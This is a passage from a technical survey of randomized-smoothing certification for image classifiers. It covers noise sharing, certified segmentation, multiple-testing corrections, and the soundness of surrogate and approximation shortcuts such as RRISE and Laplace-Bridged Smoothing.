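provided that Φ⁻¹(S) is larger than ε/σ. For example, if c is 0.9, then S is 0.95, and a perturbation of length 0.5σ leaves a similarity of at least 0.75.

The bound doesn't depend on any prompt or class, so it stays valid when the prompts change. To raise S without retraining the encoder, Xia and colleagues add a small network that removes noise before the encoder and another that refines the features after it. They report certified robustness for several encoders, including CLIP, on classification and on matching images with texts.

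However, a bound on the features must be very tight to guarantee a particular answer. Suppose an image has a cosine similarity of 0.28 with the prompt for the right class and 0.22 with the prompt for the runner-up, and the two prompts have a similarity of 0.8 with each other. Turning the image features by about 5 degrees in the worst direction would then change the answer, so the guaranteed similarity would have to be above 0.995. With c = 0.9, the bound is only 0.9 even for a perturbation of length zero. Counting the classes over stored embeddings could still certify this image, because noise rarely pushes the features in the worst direction.

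## Sharing noise and network runs across inputs

Stored noise and embeddings save work when the same image is certified again with a new model or prompt. Different inputs can also share work. A whole test set can share one set of random noise, although this alone saves no network runs. All the pixels of an image can share network runs, and inputs very close to a certified one can share its certificate.

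### One set of noise for a whole test set

The standard procedure draws new noise for every image. For 100,000 copies of a CIFAR-10 image, this takes 307 million random numbers, one for each of the 3,072 colour values in each copy. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, draw the 100,000 noise vectors once and add them to every image. (A noise vector is the list of random numbers added to one copy.)

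Voráček and Hein mainly study rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the last digits of a noisy pixel value can reveal the original value. They built a base classifier that exploits this. At σ = 0.5, the usual method certifies a one-pixel input of brightness 210 (out of 255) at radius 1.26, although the smoothed classifier gives a different answer at brightness 0, only 0.82 away. To fix this, they round every noisy value to one of a fixed set of brightness levels, sampling the rounded values directly from exactly computed probabilities. On ordinary networks, this changed certified accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points in their main comparison.

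Drawing noise this way is slow, but reusing it removes nearly all of the extra time. The table gives seconds per image on one V100 processor.

| Network and samples | Standard procedure | Exact noise, drawn once | Exact noise, new for every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110, 100,000 | 9.82 | 9.87 | 31.70 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 10,000 | 8.65 | 8.67 | 129 |

Reusing noise makes the exact method 3.2 times as fast on CIFAR-10 and 15 times as fast on ImageNet. Even so, the exact method is no faster than the standard procedure with ordinary noise, because every image still goes through the network 100,000 times. Reusing ordinary noise would save almost no time.

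Voráček and Hein got the times in the table by drawing one batch of noise, running every test image on it, and then drawing the next. Storing 100,000 noise vectors for ImageNet would take about 60 gigabytes, and reloading saved noise for every image raised the times to 10.47 and 12.36 seconds. Working batch by batch also suits sequential tests. Each image can be dropped as soon as its test reaches a decision, because the shared vectors are still independent random draws for any single image.

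### One network run for every pixel

A segmentation network gives every pixel its own class, such as road, car or sky, so one run on a noisy image gives a noise sample for every pixel. Images in Cityscapes, a collection of traffic scenes, have 1,024 × 2,048 pixels, so 100 runs give 100 samples for each of about 2.1 million pixels.

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, use this to certify whole images. They first considered two simpler approaches. Treating the complete map of labels as one class fails because a single flickering pixel changes the map. Certifying each pixel and reporting the smallest radius fails because one unstable pixel makes the procedure abstain on the entire image. Their procedure, SegCertify, instead fixes a threshold τ in advance and gives up only on the pixels that don't reach it:

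1. Run the network on a few pilot copies (10 in the image experiments) and note the most common class for each pixel.
2. Run it on n fresh copies, for example 100, and count how often each pixel gets its noted class.
3. For each pixel, compute a p-value, which is the probability of a count at least this high if the true probability of the class were exactly τ.
4. Certify the pixels whose p-values are small enough after a correction for the number of pixels, and abstain on the rest.

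Every certified pixel gets the same radius, σ·Φ⁻¹(τ), which is 0.17 for σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75. With probability at least 1 − α, no perturbation of the whole image shorter than this radius changes the prediction at any certified pixel. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses the same scheme of thresholds and abstentions to certify explanations pixel by pixel.

### Correcting for two million tests

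In an image of 2.1 million pixels, a failure probability of 0.001 per pixel would allow up to 2,100 false certificates on average. The Bonferroni correction, which CertifyAdp uses for its four stages, divides the 0.001 among the pixels, so each gets about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The correction stays valid even though the pixels share noise and influence each other's labels.

The correction takes few extra runs because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of tests. If every run agrees, 25 runs are enough to prove that one pixel exceeds τ = 0.75, and 75 are enough for 2.1 million pixels.

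Fischer and colleagues mostly use the Holm correction, which gives the same guarantee but certifies at least as many pixels. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with α/N (N is the number of pixels), the next with α/(N − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. They also suggest allowing a small number of wrong pixels. The table shows how many agreeing runs a Cityscapes pixel needs under each rule, and how often pixels with three different top-class probabilities pass.

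| Rule | Agreeing runs needed | Passes at 0.90 | Passes at 0.95 | Passes at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, no correction | 89 | 70% | 99.6% | nearly always |
| Bonferroni | 98 | 0.2% | 12% | 92% |
| Holm, after 78% of pixels have passed | 97 | 0.8% | 26% | 98% |
| Up to 0.1% of pixels may be wrong | 94 | 12% | 77% | nearly always |

(Calculated for 100 runs, τ = 0.75 and α = 0.001.)

All three pixels should be certified, since their probabilities are above 0.75. The correction therefore adds abstentions to those caused by τ. Wrong guesses from the pilot runs add more. In an experiment with simulated data, Fischer and colleagues found that wrong guesses caused most of the unnecessary abstentions, and that raising both batches from 100 runs to 1,000 nearly eliminated them.

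On real images, few pixels seem close enough to the limit for the choice of correction to matter. Using Bonferroni instead of Holm raised the share of abstentions on Cityscapes by at most 0.3 percentage points in most settings and by 1.7 points when the network combined several image sizes.

The number of runs also limits τ. With 300 runs and a Bonferroni correction, a pixel can't be certified at a τ above 0.931, even if every run agrees on it. Fischer and colleagues observed this limit as a sudden drop in certified accuracy just above τ = 0.92.

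### Accuracy, abstentions and running time

The next table gives results for 100 Cityscapes images on one consumer graphics card. At a scale of 0.25, the network runs on a noisy image shrunk to a quarter of its width and height, and the procedure then enlarges the labels to full size.

| Scale | σ | τ | Runs | Radius | Pixels certified correctly | Abstained | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
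| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.17 | 84% | 7% | 70 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 500 | 0.41 | 83% | 11% | 229 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 500 | 0.82 | 77% | 20% | 230 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.17 | 88% | 6% | 76 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.17 | 88% | 11% | 93 |

Without smoothing, the same noise-trained network labels 87% of the pixels correctly at scale 0.25 and 91% at full scale. A network trained without noise reaches 97% at full scale. Shrinking the image averages out some of the noise, which probably explains why the half-size images have the fewest abstentions.

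At scale 0.25, one run takes about 0.37 seconds, so the usual 100,000 runs would take more than ten hours per image. SegCertify avoids this by testing a single modest threshold. About 30 of the 70 seconds in the first row go to computing p-values. With 100 runs, a pixel's count can take only 101 values, so a precomputed table of 101 p-values would remove nearly all of that time.

The method does much worse on Pascal Context, a set of everyday photographs with 59 classes. At full scale and radius 0.17, it certified 55% of the pixels correctly and abstained on 22%. At scale 0.25 and radius 0.82, it certified 10% correctly and abstained on 61%. Fischer and colleagues also tested it on three-dimensional objects of 2,048 points each, where the network assigns each point to a part such as a wing or a wheel. With 1,000 runs and radius 0.17, it abstained on 32% of the points, or 16% when the network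 also received the direction of the surface at each point. Noise can move a point onto a different part of the object, so the task itself causes some of this instability.

In images, abstentions are most common where two objects meet. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues measured this on four datasets in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024). Their method, AdaptiveCertify, reduces abstentions by certifying a broader class. If the prediction for a pixel varies between "car" and "truck", the pixel can still get a certificate for "vehicle". The method uses the pilot runs to choose how broad each pixel's class has to be and the fresh runs to test that class, so it needs no additional network runs.

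| Dataset | Abstained, SegCertify | At object boundaries | Elsewhere | Abstained, AdaptiveCertify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 7.3% | 19.3% | 5.1% | 5.2% |
| ACDC (traffic in bad conditions) | 21.8% | 35.0% | 20.2% | 16.4% |
| PASCAL-Context | 20.6% | 26.8% | 20.0% | 16.1% |
| COCO-Stuff-10K (171 classes) | 21.7% | 26.4% | 20.5% | 14.2% |

(The boundary and elsewhere columns are for SegCertify, on the first 100 images of each dataset.)

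Broader classes cut abstentions by 22% to 35%, but they carry less information. Anani and colleagues therefore also use a score that gives less credit for broad classes than for specific ones, which improves by only 1% to 4%.

### A certificate that covers nearby inputs

A certificate at one input also says something about its neighbours. Suppose the standard procedure certifies an input x for "cat" at radius R, and another input x′ is at distance d from x, with d less than R. Any point y within R − d of x′ satisfies

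‖y − x‖ ≤ ‖y − x′‖ + ‖x′ − x‖ < (R − d) + d = R,

so y is inside the certified ball around x and the smoothed classifier also returns "cat" there. The input x′ therefore inherits the radius R − d without a single new sample. If R is 0.5 and d is 0.1, x′ gets a radius of 0.4. Its certificate can be false only if the one at x is, so any number of neighbours can inherit from x without increasing the failure probability.

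The inherited radius is the worst case. The same argument in the other direction shows that if R₀ is the largest radius certifiable from p_A at x, the largest at x′ is between R₀ − d and R₀ + d. Sampling at x′ directly may therefore give a much larger radius than the inherited one.

Two inputs must be nearly identical for this to save anything. Changing every colour value by a single brightness step moves a CIFAR-10 image by 0.22 and an ImageNet image by 1.52. Two different photographs are much further apart than any radius in this field. The rule could help a service that receives many nearly identical copies of one image, or someone certifying small images before and after a slight change in encoding.

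Published uses of the rule have other aims. Voráček and Hein use it for inputs that are not already rounded. They move the input to the nearest point of a fine grid, certify that point, and subtract the distance moved from the certified radius. They report a maximum loss of 0.055 for CIFAR-10 with a grid spacing of 0.001, but their formula gives 0.028.

*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), an earlier paper by Fischer, Baader and Vechev, applies the same geometry to inputs that an attacker may already have changed. If the radius certified at the changed image is larger than the change, the ball contains the original image, so both have the same smoothed class. The paper also warns that this reasoning can fail for transformations such as rotations. Rotating an image and then rotating it back doesn't restore every pixel exactly, so a certificate around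 the rotated image may not cover the original.

In *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2022) try to enlarge radii with the rule by searching near x for another centre whose certified ball contains the ball around x. They then give x the radius of that larger ball minus the distance between the centres. They report a larger radius for more than 80% of the images in Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with an average increase of 5%. Each step of the search estimates a new radius using 1,000 to 1,500 samples, so the search uses more network runs than ordinary certification.

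The theorem of Cohen and colleagues limits what such a search can find. If p_A is p at one input, it is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) at any input a distance d away. So if a neighbour at distance d has radius r₂, the radius at x computed from x's own exact probabilities is already at least r₂ − d, and a single neighbour can't improve on it. The same holds for the formula with p_B. Cullen and colleagues also combine several balls and use the fact that pixel values can't leave their allowed range, and both extensions can bring real gains. Chance may also contribute, because the search keeps the best of many noisy estimates. For the result to be sound, α has to cover all the steps together.

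### Failures that come together

Sharing noise across a test set leaves each certificate's failure probability at α, because each image still gets 100,000 independent noise vectors. But failures are no longer independent across images. The classifier will often misclassify two similar images under the same noise vectors, so an unlucky noise sample can make both certificates false.

Sharing noise across inputs affects the probability that all the certificates are true, but not the expected number of false certificates, which is at most 0.5 for 500 inputs at α = 0.001.

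| Inputs | Expected false certificates, at most | Chance of none, separate noise | Chance of none, any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | at least 0.61 | at least 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | at least 0.37 | no guarantee |
| 10,000 | 10 | at least 0.00005 | no guarantee |

The last column is the union bound, which is reached only if no two certificates fail together. With shared noise, certificates for similar images probably tend to fail together. If all 500 images were identical, every certificate would be true with probability at least 0.999, and otherwise all 500 would be false. Sharing noise doesn't change the average number of false certificates, but they occur less often and in larger groups.

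Voráček and Hein remark that the literature doesn't require certificate failures to be independent. This is true for individual certificates, but Cohen and colleagues assume independence when they correct a measured certified accuracy to get a lower bound on the true one, so their correction is not valid with shared noise.

A researcher who wants all 500 certificates to be true with probability at least 0.999 can divide α by 500. This is valid however the certificates depend on one another. With 100,000 samples, it shrinks the radius of the "cat" input (p_A = 0.8) by less than 1% and lowers the largest certifiable radius from 3.81σ to 3.65σ.

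Running two networks on the same noise removes part of the random difference between their results. This helps when comparing the networks, as long as the results aren't treated as independent. Ugare and colleagues reuse stored seeds in this way to measure how often a modified network disagrees with the original.

### Noise that someone knows in advance

The guarantee assumes that the noise is independent of both the network and the input. A stored set of noise vectors can break this assumption, because someone may see the vectors before choosing the network or the input.

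An attacker who knows the stored noise vectors can search for an input that passes certification by chance. With 100 vectors, 66 agreeing runs are enough for a certificate. An input with p_A = 0.5 should not get one, but about one in 1,100 such inputs reaches 66 or more. The attacker can test candidates privately and submit one that passes. That input will pass every time with the stored noise, though it would almost certainly fail with fresh noise. With 100,000 vectors, the attack is much less useful, because the best of a billion random candidates would get a radius of only about 0.01σ. A search guided by the network's gradients could find an input with a larger radius.

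The problem is far worse if the developer knows the noise before building the network. A dishonest developer could write a base classifier that subtracts each stored noise vector from its input and checks whether the result is a clean image, meaning that every colour value is a whole number of brightness steps. If one subtraction passes, the input must be a noisy copy from the certification run, and the classifier returns the class that an ordinary, undefended network gives to the clean image. All 100,000 runs then agree, and every image gets the maximum radius of 3.81σ. On fresh noise the check would almost never pass, so the certificates would be no evidence of the classifier's robustness in use.

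Voráček and Hein show that rounding errors allow a similar trick with a known test set. They built a classifier that the standard procedure certifies at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images grouped into two classes, although every image has an adversarial example within distance 1. They also point out that the base classifier's answers must not depend on earlier runs. A classifier that returns one class for its first million runs and another afterwards would get false certificates at the maximum radius for the first nine inputs.

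The problem can also arise by accident. If a developer trains 20 networks, certifies them all on the same stored noise and reports the best one, the selection favours a network that happened to do well on that noise. Certifying the chosen network again on fresh noise restores the guarantee. A photograph taken after the noise was drawn causes no problem, as long as nobody used the noise to select it.

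Inherited radii are safer in this respect because the certificate at x covers every point in its ball at once. An attacker who picks x′ after seeing all the noise therefore gains nothing, provided that x and the network were chosen independently of the noise.

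## Replacing sampling with a prediction or an approximation

Some methods skip nearly all of the noisy runs and estimate p_A by other means. They often put the estimate through the same radius formula, so the output looks like an ordinary certificate, but none of the three methods below guarantees the radius for an individual input. The estimated radius is too large whenever the estimate of p_A is too high, whereas ordinary certification keeps the probability of too large a radius to at most α for every input.

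### Predicting the class counts

In *Accelerated Smoothing*, Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024) trained a surrogate network to predict the counts that sampling would produce. They ran the base classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image and recorded the share of copies assigned to each class. The surrogate learns to predict these shares from the clean image.

To certify a new image, the method first runs the base classifier on 100 noisy copies to find the top class. If the surrogate predicts the same top class, the method multiplies the predicted share for that class by 100,000, treats the result as a count of successes, and computes the Clopper–Pearson bound and the radius as usual.

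That bound allows only for chance variation in a count, whereas a predicted count has the surrogate's own error, whose size is unknown. Suppose the surrogate predicts 0.85 for the "cat" input, whose true p_A is 0.8. The bound is then 0.8465, which gives a radius of 0.51 at σ = 0.5, although the true radius is 0.42. The 100 real runs guard against an error only in the class. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the surrogate can overestimate or underestimate the radius.

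A comparison by Lin and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often this happens. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, with noisy training, the surrogate method certified 30.4% of images at radius 1.0, compared with 21.8% for the standard procedure. If both used the same base classifier, more than a quarter of the surrogate's certificates at that radius are not supported by 100,000 real samples.

Bhardwaj and colleagues claim a nearly 600-fold speedup, while Lin and colleagues measured a speedup of about 25-fold, from 9.8 seconds per image to 0.4. Neither figure includes the 180 to 190 hours spent sampling the training data. In that time, the standard procedure could certify about 58,000 images at the 11.5 seconds per image that Bhardwaj and colleagues measured for it, almost six times the 10,000 in the CIFAR-10 test set.

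### Correcting the prediction

Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, call it unsafe to certify from raw predictions and add a correction. Their surrogate starts as a copy of the base classifier, and training changes only its last layer. The training targets are class counts from 10,000 noisy copies of each training image, which takes 500 million runs for CIFAR-10. The correction then needs one round of sampling on held-out images:

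1. Set aside some images that played no part in training, for example 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images.
2. For each one, run the base classifier on noisy copies and compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the probability of the surrogate's class.
3. Subtract this bound from the probability that the surrogate predicted.
4. Sort the 1,000 differences and pick one as the offset. If 25% of inputs may fail, this is the 752nd smallest.

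For a new image, one run of the surrogate gives a predicted probability q, and the radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(q − offset). The offset is set by conformal calibration on held-out inputs. If new inputs come from the same distribution, q − offset exceeds p_A for at most 25% of them.

The main experiments allow this 25%, whereas the standard procedure allows 0.1%. Park and colleagues also report the offsets for stricter settings. The table adds the largest radius each offset allows, which occurs when the surrogate is completely certain of its class.

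| Allowed failures | CIFAR-10: offset | Largest radius | CIFAR-100: offset | Largest radius | Tiny ImageNet: offset | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.02 | 2.05σ | 0.16 | 0.99σ | 0.10 | 1.28σ |
| 10% | 0.14 | 1.08σ | 0.44 | 0.15σ | 0.33 | 0.44σ |
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.77σ | 0.57 | none | 0.45 | 0.13σ |
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.25σ | 0.76 | none | 0.66 | none |

At a failure rate of 1%, the method can certify nothing on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) or Tiny ImageNet, because even a prediction of 1 falls below one half after the subtraction. A failure rate of 0.1% is impossible with 1,000 held-out images, since it requires about 2,000 when the ranking step gets half of the allowed failure rate. With sampling, a stricter failure rate lowers the bound far less. For the "cat" input with 10,000 samples, going from a failure probability of 25% to 0.1% lowers the bound on p_A only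 from 0.797 to 0.787.

Park and colleagues report that certified accuracy at radius 0 stays within 0.84 percentage points of sampling. On CIFAR-10 it is 70.3%, compared with 70.9% for sampling. However, the reported accuracy is the same at every offset. On CIFAR-100 it is still 33.9% at an offset of 0.76, where no image can have a certificate. These figures are therefore probably ordinary accuracy, and the small gap is little evidence about the radii.

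The paper doesn't report how often the surrogate overstates a radius. The closest check is on inputs whose corrected probability lies between 0.5 and 0.75, where the surrogate's average radius matches sampling's to two decimals on all four datasets. These probabilities limit the radius to between 0 and 0.67σ, so the averages could match even if the two methods disagreed about most images.

The offsets also measure prediction error. An offset of 0.16 on CIFAR-100 means the prediction exceeded the sampled bound by more than 0.16 for about a quarter of the held-out images. When Park and colleagues applied the same correction to a surrogate trained with the loss function of Bhardwaj and colleagues, the offset at the 25% level was 0.28 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on CIFAR-100.

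They attribute that surrogate's weaker results to its loss function, whose gradients are biased when the training counts are noisy. Their own tests suggest that the starting weights matter more. The surrogate's reported accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 17.8% to 40.0% when it started from the base classifier's weights, while RRISE's accuracy fell from 33.9% to 24.2% when it started from random weights and trained every layer.

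### An average over inputs

The conformal guarantee applies to the stream of inputs as a whole, not to each input. The standard procedure gives hard and easy inputs the same protection because its randomness comes from the noise. With the conformal guarantee, most of the randomness comes from which input arrives, so the surrogate can overstate the radius of a particular image every time without violating the guarantee, provided such images are rare enough.

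The failure rate can also be higher among certified inputs than among all inputs. If 250 of 1,000 inputs have a bound that is too high and only 500 get a certificate, up to half of the certificates can be false. Park and colleagues state a corollary that a positive radius implies, with probability at least 75%, that the surrogate and the smoothed classifier agree. Their proof gives that probability over all inputs, not over those with a positive radius.

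The assumption that new inputs resemble the held-out ones is most doubtful under attack, because attackers choose the input and the surrogate is an ordinary network that they can fool. Park and colleagues list distribution shift as a limitation and suggest recalibrating when the inputs change, but after any recalibration an attacker can still search for an image on which the surrogate is wrong.

Their system also returns the surrogate's answer instead of the smoothed classifier's. Suppose an image has a valid radius of 0.3, and an attacker shifts it by 0.1. The smoothed classifier's answer stays the same, but the surrogate's could change. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the smoothed classifier for predictions.

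The training runs save more computation than they use after about 50,000 CIFAR-10 images if the alternative is 10,000 samples per image, and after about 200,000 images if it is one of the two adaptive methods that Park and colleagues tested. Those methods measured radii with 5,900 to 7,300 samples per image. Voráček's betting test needs fewer samples because it checks only one radius, so compared with that test the training runs would need between about 130,000 and 940,000 images, depending on the radius and the network.

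### Calculating the effect of the noise

Lin and colleagues need no surrogate and no training data made by sampling. Their method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, calculates how noise would affect the network's class scores from a single clean image:

1. Run the network once on the clean image and keep its features φ(x), the outputs of the second-to-last layer. Also compute the Jacobian J, a matrix that gives the rate at which each feature changes with each pixel value.
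2. Assume that the features change linearly under noise ε, so that φ(x + ε) ≈ φ(x) + Jε.
3. Multiply by the weights W of the last layer to get the logits. Under the linear assumption, Gaussian noise gives normally distributed logits with mean Wφ(x) and covariance σ²·WJJᵀWᵀ. The method adds terms for uncertainty about W, which it treats as random around the trained values.
4. Replace this distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities that add up to 1.
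5. Draw 100,000 such lists, count how often the top class has the largest probability, and compute the Clopper–Pearson bound and the radius from this count.

For K classes whose logits have means m_k and variances v_k, the Dirichlet distribution in step 4 has the parameters

a_k = (1/v_k) · (1 − 2/K + (e^(m_k)/K²) · Σ_j e^(−m_j)).

This conversion, the "Laplace bridge" in the name, ignores the correlations between the logits. Drawing from a Dirichlet distribution takes almost no time because it doesn't involve the network.

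Step 1 takes longer than one run because computing the Jacobian usually requires one backward pass per feature. A ResNet-110 has 64 features and a ViT-B/16 has 768, so this is still far below 100,000 runs.

### Whether the bound covers the true p_A

The Clopper–Pearson bound in step 5 is a valid lower bound on the probability that the top class wins under the Dirichlet distribution. It is a lower bound on p_A only if that probability is at most p_A, and steps 2 to 4 can each break this condition.

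Lin and colleagues support their claim of validity with a theorem about step 4. The theorem bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, between the distribution of class probabilities implied by the normal logits and the Dirichlet distribution. The bound is a constant times the size of the logit covariance, plus smaller terms. The theorem assumes that the covariance is small, that the softmax function (which turns logits into probabilities) has bounded derivatives, and that both distributions have smooth densities near their mean.

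The theorem doesn't cover the linear approximation in step 2, and the paper never computes the constant. Even if the constant were known, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing would need to subtract a corresponding amount from its bound, and it subtracts nothing. For example, by Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.01 means the probability of an event can differ by up to 0.07 between the two distributions, so a valid bound would have to subtract 0.07.

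The proof also has a gap. It uses a Dirichlet distribution with the same mean and covariance matrix as the class probabilities. Once the mean is fixed, a Dirichlet distribution has only one free parameter, so with more than two classes it generally can't match the covariance matrix.

Step 4 alone can change the radius, as an example with two classes shows. Let their logits be z and −z, where z is normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 1. The first class wins whenever z is positive, which has probability 0.841, so the radius is 1.00σ. The conversion gives a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 2.10 and 0.28, under which the first class wins with probability 0.943 and the radius is about 1.6σ. With a variance of 0.1, the true radius is 3.16σ and the Dirichlet one is about 4.05σ. The smaller variance brings the two distributions closer together overall, but the radius depends on the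 probability of rare events, which still differs between them.

The linear approximation is probably the larger problem, because it holds for small perturbations and the noise is large. At σ = 0.5, a typical noise vector has length 28 on CIFAR-10 and 194 on ImageNet, the same as a uniform mid-grey image of that size. The method uses the network's slope at the clean image to predict its behaviour at this distance, although adversarial perturbations of length 1 or less can change an ordinary network's answer.

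Suppose the network is given an input layer that rounds every pixel value to the nearest of the 256 brightness levels. Its answers on stored images stay the same, but the Jacobian J becomes zero because a tiny change to a pixel no longer has any effect. The noise then drops out of the covariance, so the estimate of p_A no longer depends on σ. The radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p) therefore grows in proportion to σ, and the method would certify perturbations of any size given a large enough σ. The standard procedure would handle this network correctly because it runs the network on the actual noisy copies.

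### The results next to real sampling

Lin and colleagues' main table gives certified accuracy at σ = 0.5 and the time per image on an A100 processor. This allows an indirect check of their bound on p_A against heavy sampling, though they don't compare the two image by image.

| Dataset and method | Training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard procedure | clean images | 8.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 9.8 |
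| CIFAR-10, standard procedure | noisy images | 63.4% | 41.4% | 21.8% | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-10, betting test | noisy images | 63.6% | 40.9% | 22.0% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace-Bridged | clean images | 85.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% | 0.7 |
| ImageNet, standard procedure | clean images | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 123.5 |
| ImageNet, standard procedure | noisy images | 56.5% | 45.4% | 34.6% | 123.5 |
| ImageNet, betting test | noisy images | 56.4% | 45.6% | 34.2% | 24.9 |
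| ImageNet, Laplace-Bridged | clean images | 67.0% | 58.2% | 46.5% | 10.8 |

Lin and colleagues present the Laplace-Bridged rows as showing stronger certified robustness without noisy training. The clean-training rows contradict this if they use the same network, which the paper's description suggests they do.

At σ = 0.5, a certificate at radius 1.0 requires p_A to be at least 0.977. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing certifies the correct class at this radius on 75.2% of the CIFAR-10 images. With 100,000 real samples, the standard procedure could show that the correct class has a probability above one half on only 8.4%. On at least 66.8% of the images, the method therefore assigns a probability of 0.977 or more to a class whose real probability is at most about 0.51. The same holds for at least 46.1% of the ImageNet images, so these radii don't describe the smoothed classifier.

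The results for networks trained on noisy images support the same conclusion. Lin and colleagues found that noisy training, which the standard procedure needs, slightly lowered the certified accuracy of their method. They say noisy training makes the logits more variable, moving them outside the range where the approximation is accurate. A simpler explanation is that the method mostly measures the network's accuracy and sensitivity at the clean image, and noisy training reduces accuracy there.

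The table also shows that Laplace-Bridged Smoothing was only 1.7 times as fast as the betting test on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 times as fast on ImageNet. The betting test is sound, and it certified almost exactly the same share of images as the standard procedure.

### Small devices and uses for an estimate

The case for speed is strongest on small devices. Lin and colleagues argue that robots and vehicles have to certify decisions where they make them, in real time, on hardware that can't run many noisy copies in parallel. They measured these times per CIFAR-10 image:

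| Device and network | Standard procedure | Laplace-Bridged | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano, ResNet-110 | 91.8 s | 2.8 s | 33 times |
| Jetson Orin Nano, SqueezeNet | 33.3 s | 1.2 s | 28 times |
| Raspberry Pi 4, SqueezeNet | 690.9 s | 1.4 s | 494 times |
| Raspberry Pi 4, ShuffleNet | 240.2 s | 0.9 s | 267 times |

(The baseline uses 100,000 samples per image.)

The speedup is largest on the Raspberry Pi because it ran the networks on its main processor, which has only four cores. The baseline is also the slowest option available. If time is proportional to the number of runs, the Raspberry Pi can run SqueezeNet on 200 noisy copies in the same 1.4 seconds, enough for 100 pilot samples and 100 certification samples. This gives a sound certificate at radius σ if at least 95 of the 100 certification samples agree. The network would need noisy training, and the largest possible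 radius would be 1.50σ.

Speed doesn't justify using a false bound against an attacker, who can look for the inputs on which it fails. A developer could still use a surrogate to screen images, then run the full procedure only on those that seem likely to pass at the chosen radius. An overestimate would waste samples and an underestimate would lose a certificate, but neither would produce a false certificate, because every certificate would still come from real samples.

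Screening saves a modest amount of time. On CIFAR-10 with noisy training, the standard procedure certified 41.4% of the images at radius 0.5. A perfect screen that takes 0.4 seconds per image would cut the average time from 9.8 seconds to about 4.5, but the betting test takes 1.2 seconds without any screen.

Estimates could help more when the goal is the radius itself. Input-specific sampling often uses too many samples, because it sets the number for each input from only 100 pilot samples. An accurate surrogate could reduce that number, and the certificate would remain sound even if the surrogate were wrong, as long as the bound counts only samples drawn after the number is set.

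### Noise with few enough values to try them all

When the noise can take only a few values, a method can remove the sampling error without introducing a new one. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L₁ Certified Robustness* (Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi, 2021) does this by running the base classifier on every possible noisy copy of the input. The share of runs that return the top class is then exactly p_A, so the certificate needs no confidence bound and has no failure probability.

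Their noise doesn't add anything to the pixels. It divides the brightness range from 0 to 1 at cut points a distance of 2λ apart, with a random starting position, and replaces each pixel value with the midpoint of the interval that contains it. If an attacker changes one value by t, the classifier's input changes only if a cut falls between the old and the new value, which has probability at most t/(2λ). By the union bound, changing many values affects the classifier's input with probability at most the sum of all the changes divided by 2λ. The probability of any class can't move by more than this, so the smoothed answer is safe up to a radius of

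2λ · (p_A − ½).

The union bound holds even when the cuts in different pixels are dependent, so Levine and Feizi set them all with one random number, plus a fixed shift for each pixel. Stored images have 256 brightness levels, so this number needs only 2λ · 255 distinct values. With λ = 2, running the classifier on all of them takes 1,020 runs, about 1% of the standard budget. If the top class wins 816 of these runs, p_A is exactly 0.8 and the radius is 1.2. The radius is at most λ, which it reaches when all the runs agree.

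This radius limits the sum of the absolute changes to the pixel values. A radius of 1.2 covers changes that add up to 306 brightness steps, such as one step in each of 306 values. In the Euclidean length used for Gaussian smoothing, the same certificate on CIFAR-10 guarantees a radius of only about 0.02, because an attacker can spread a perturbation thinly over all 3,072 values. Gaussian smoothing has no similar shortcut because its theorem needs independent noise in every value, which gives far too many combinations to try.

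Levine and Feizi had used the same principle in 2020 against patch attacks, in which the attacker can completely change a small region of the image. Their classifier sees only one vertical band of the image at a time and runs once for each band position, which is 32 times for a CIFAR-10 image.
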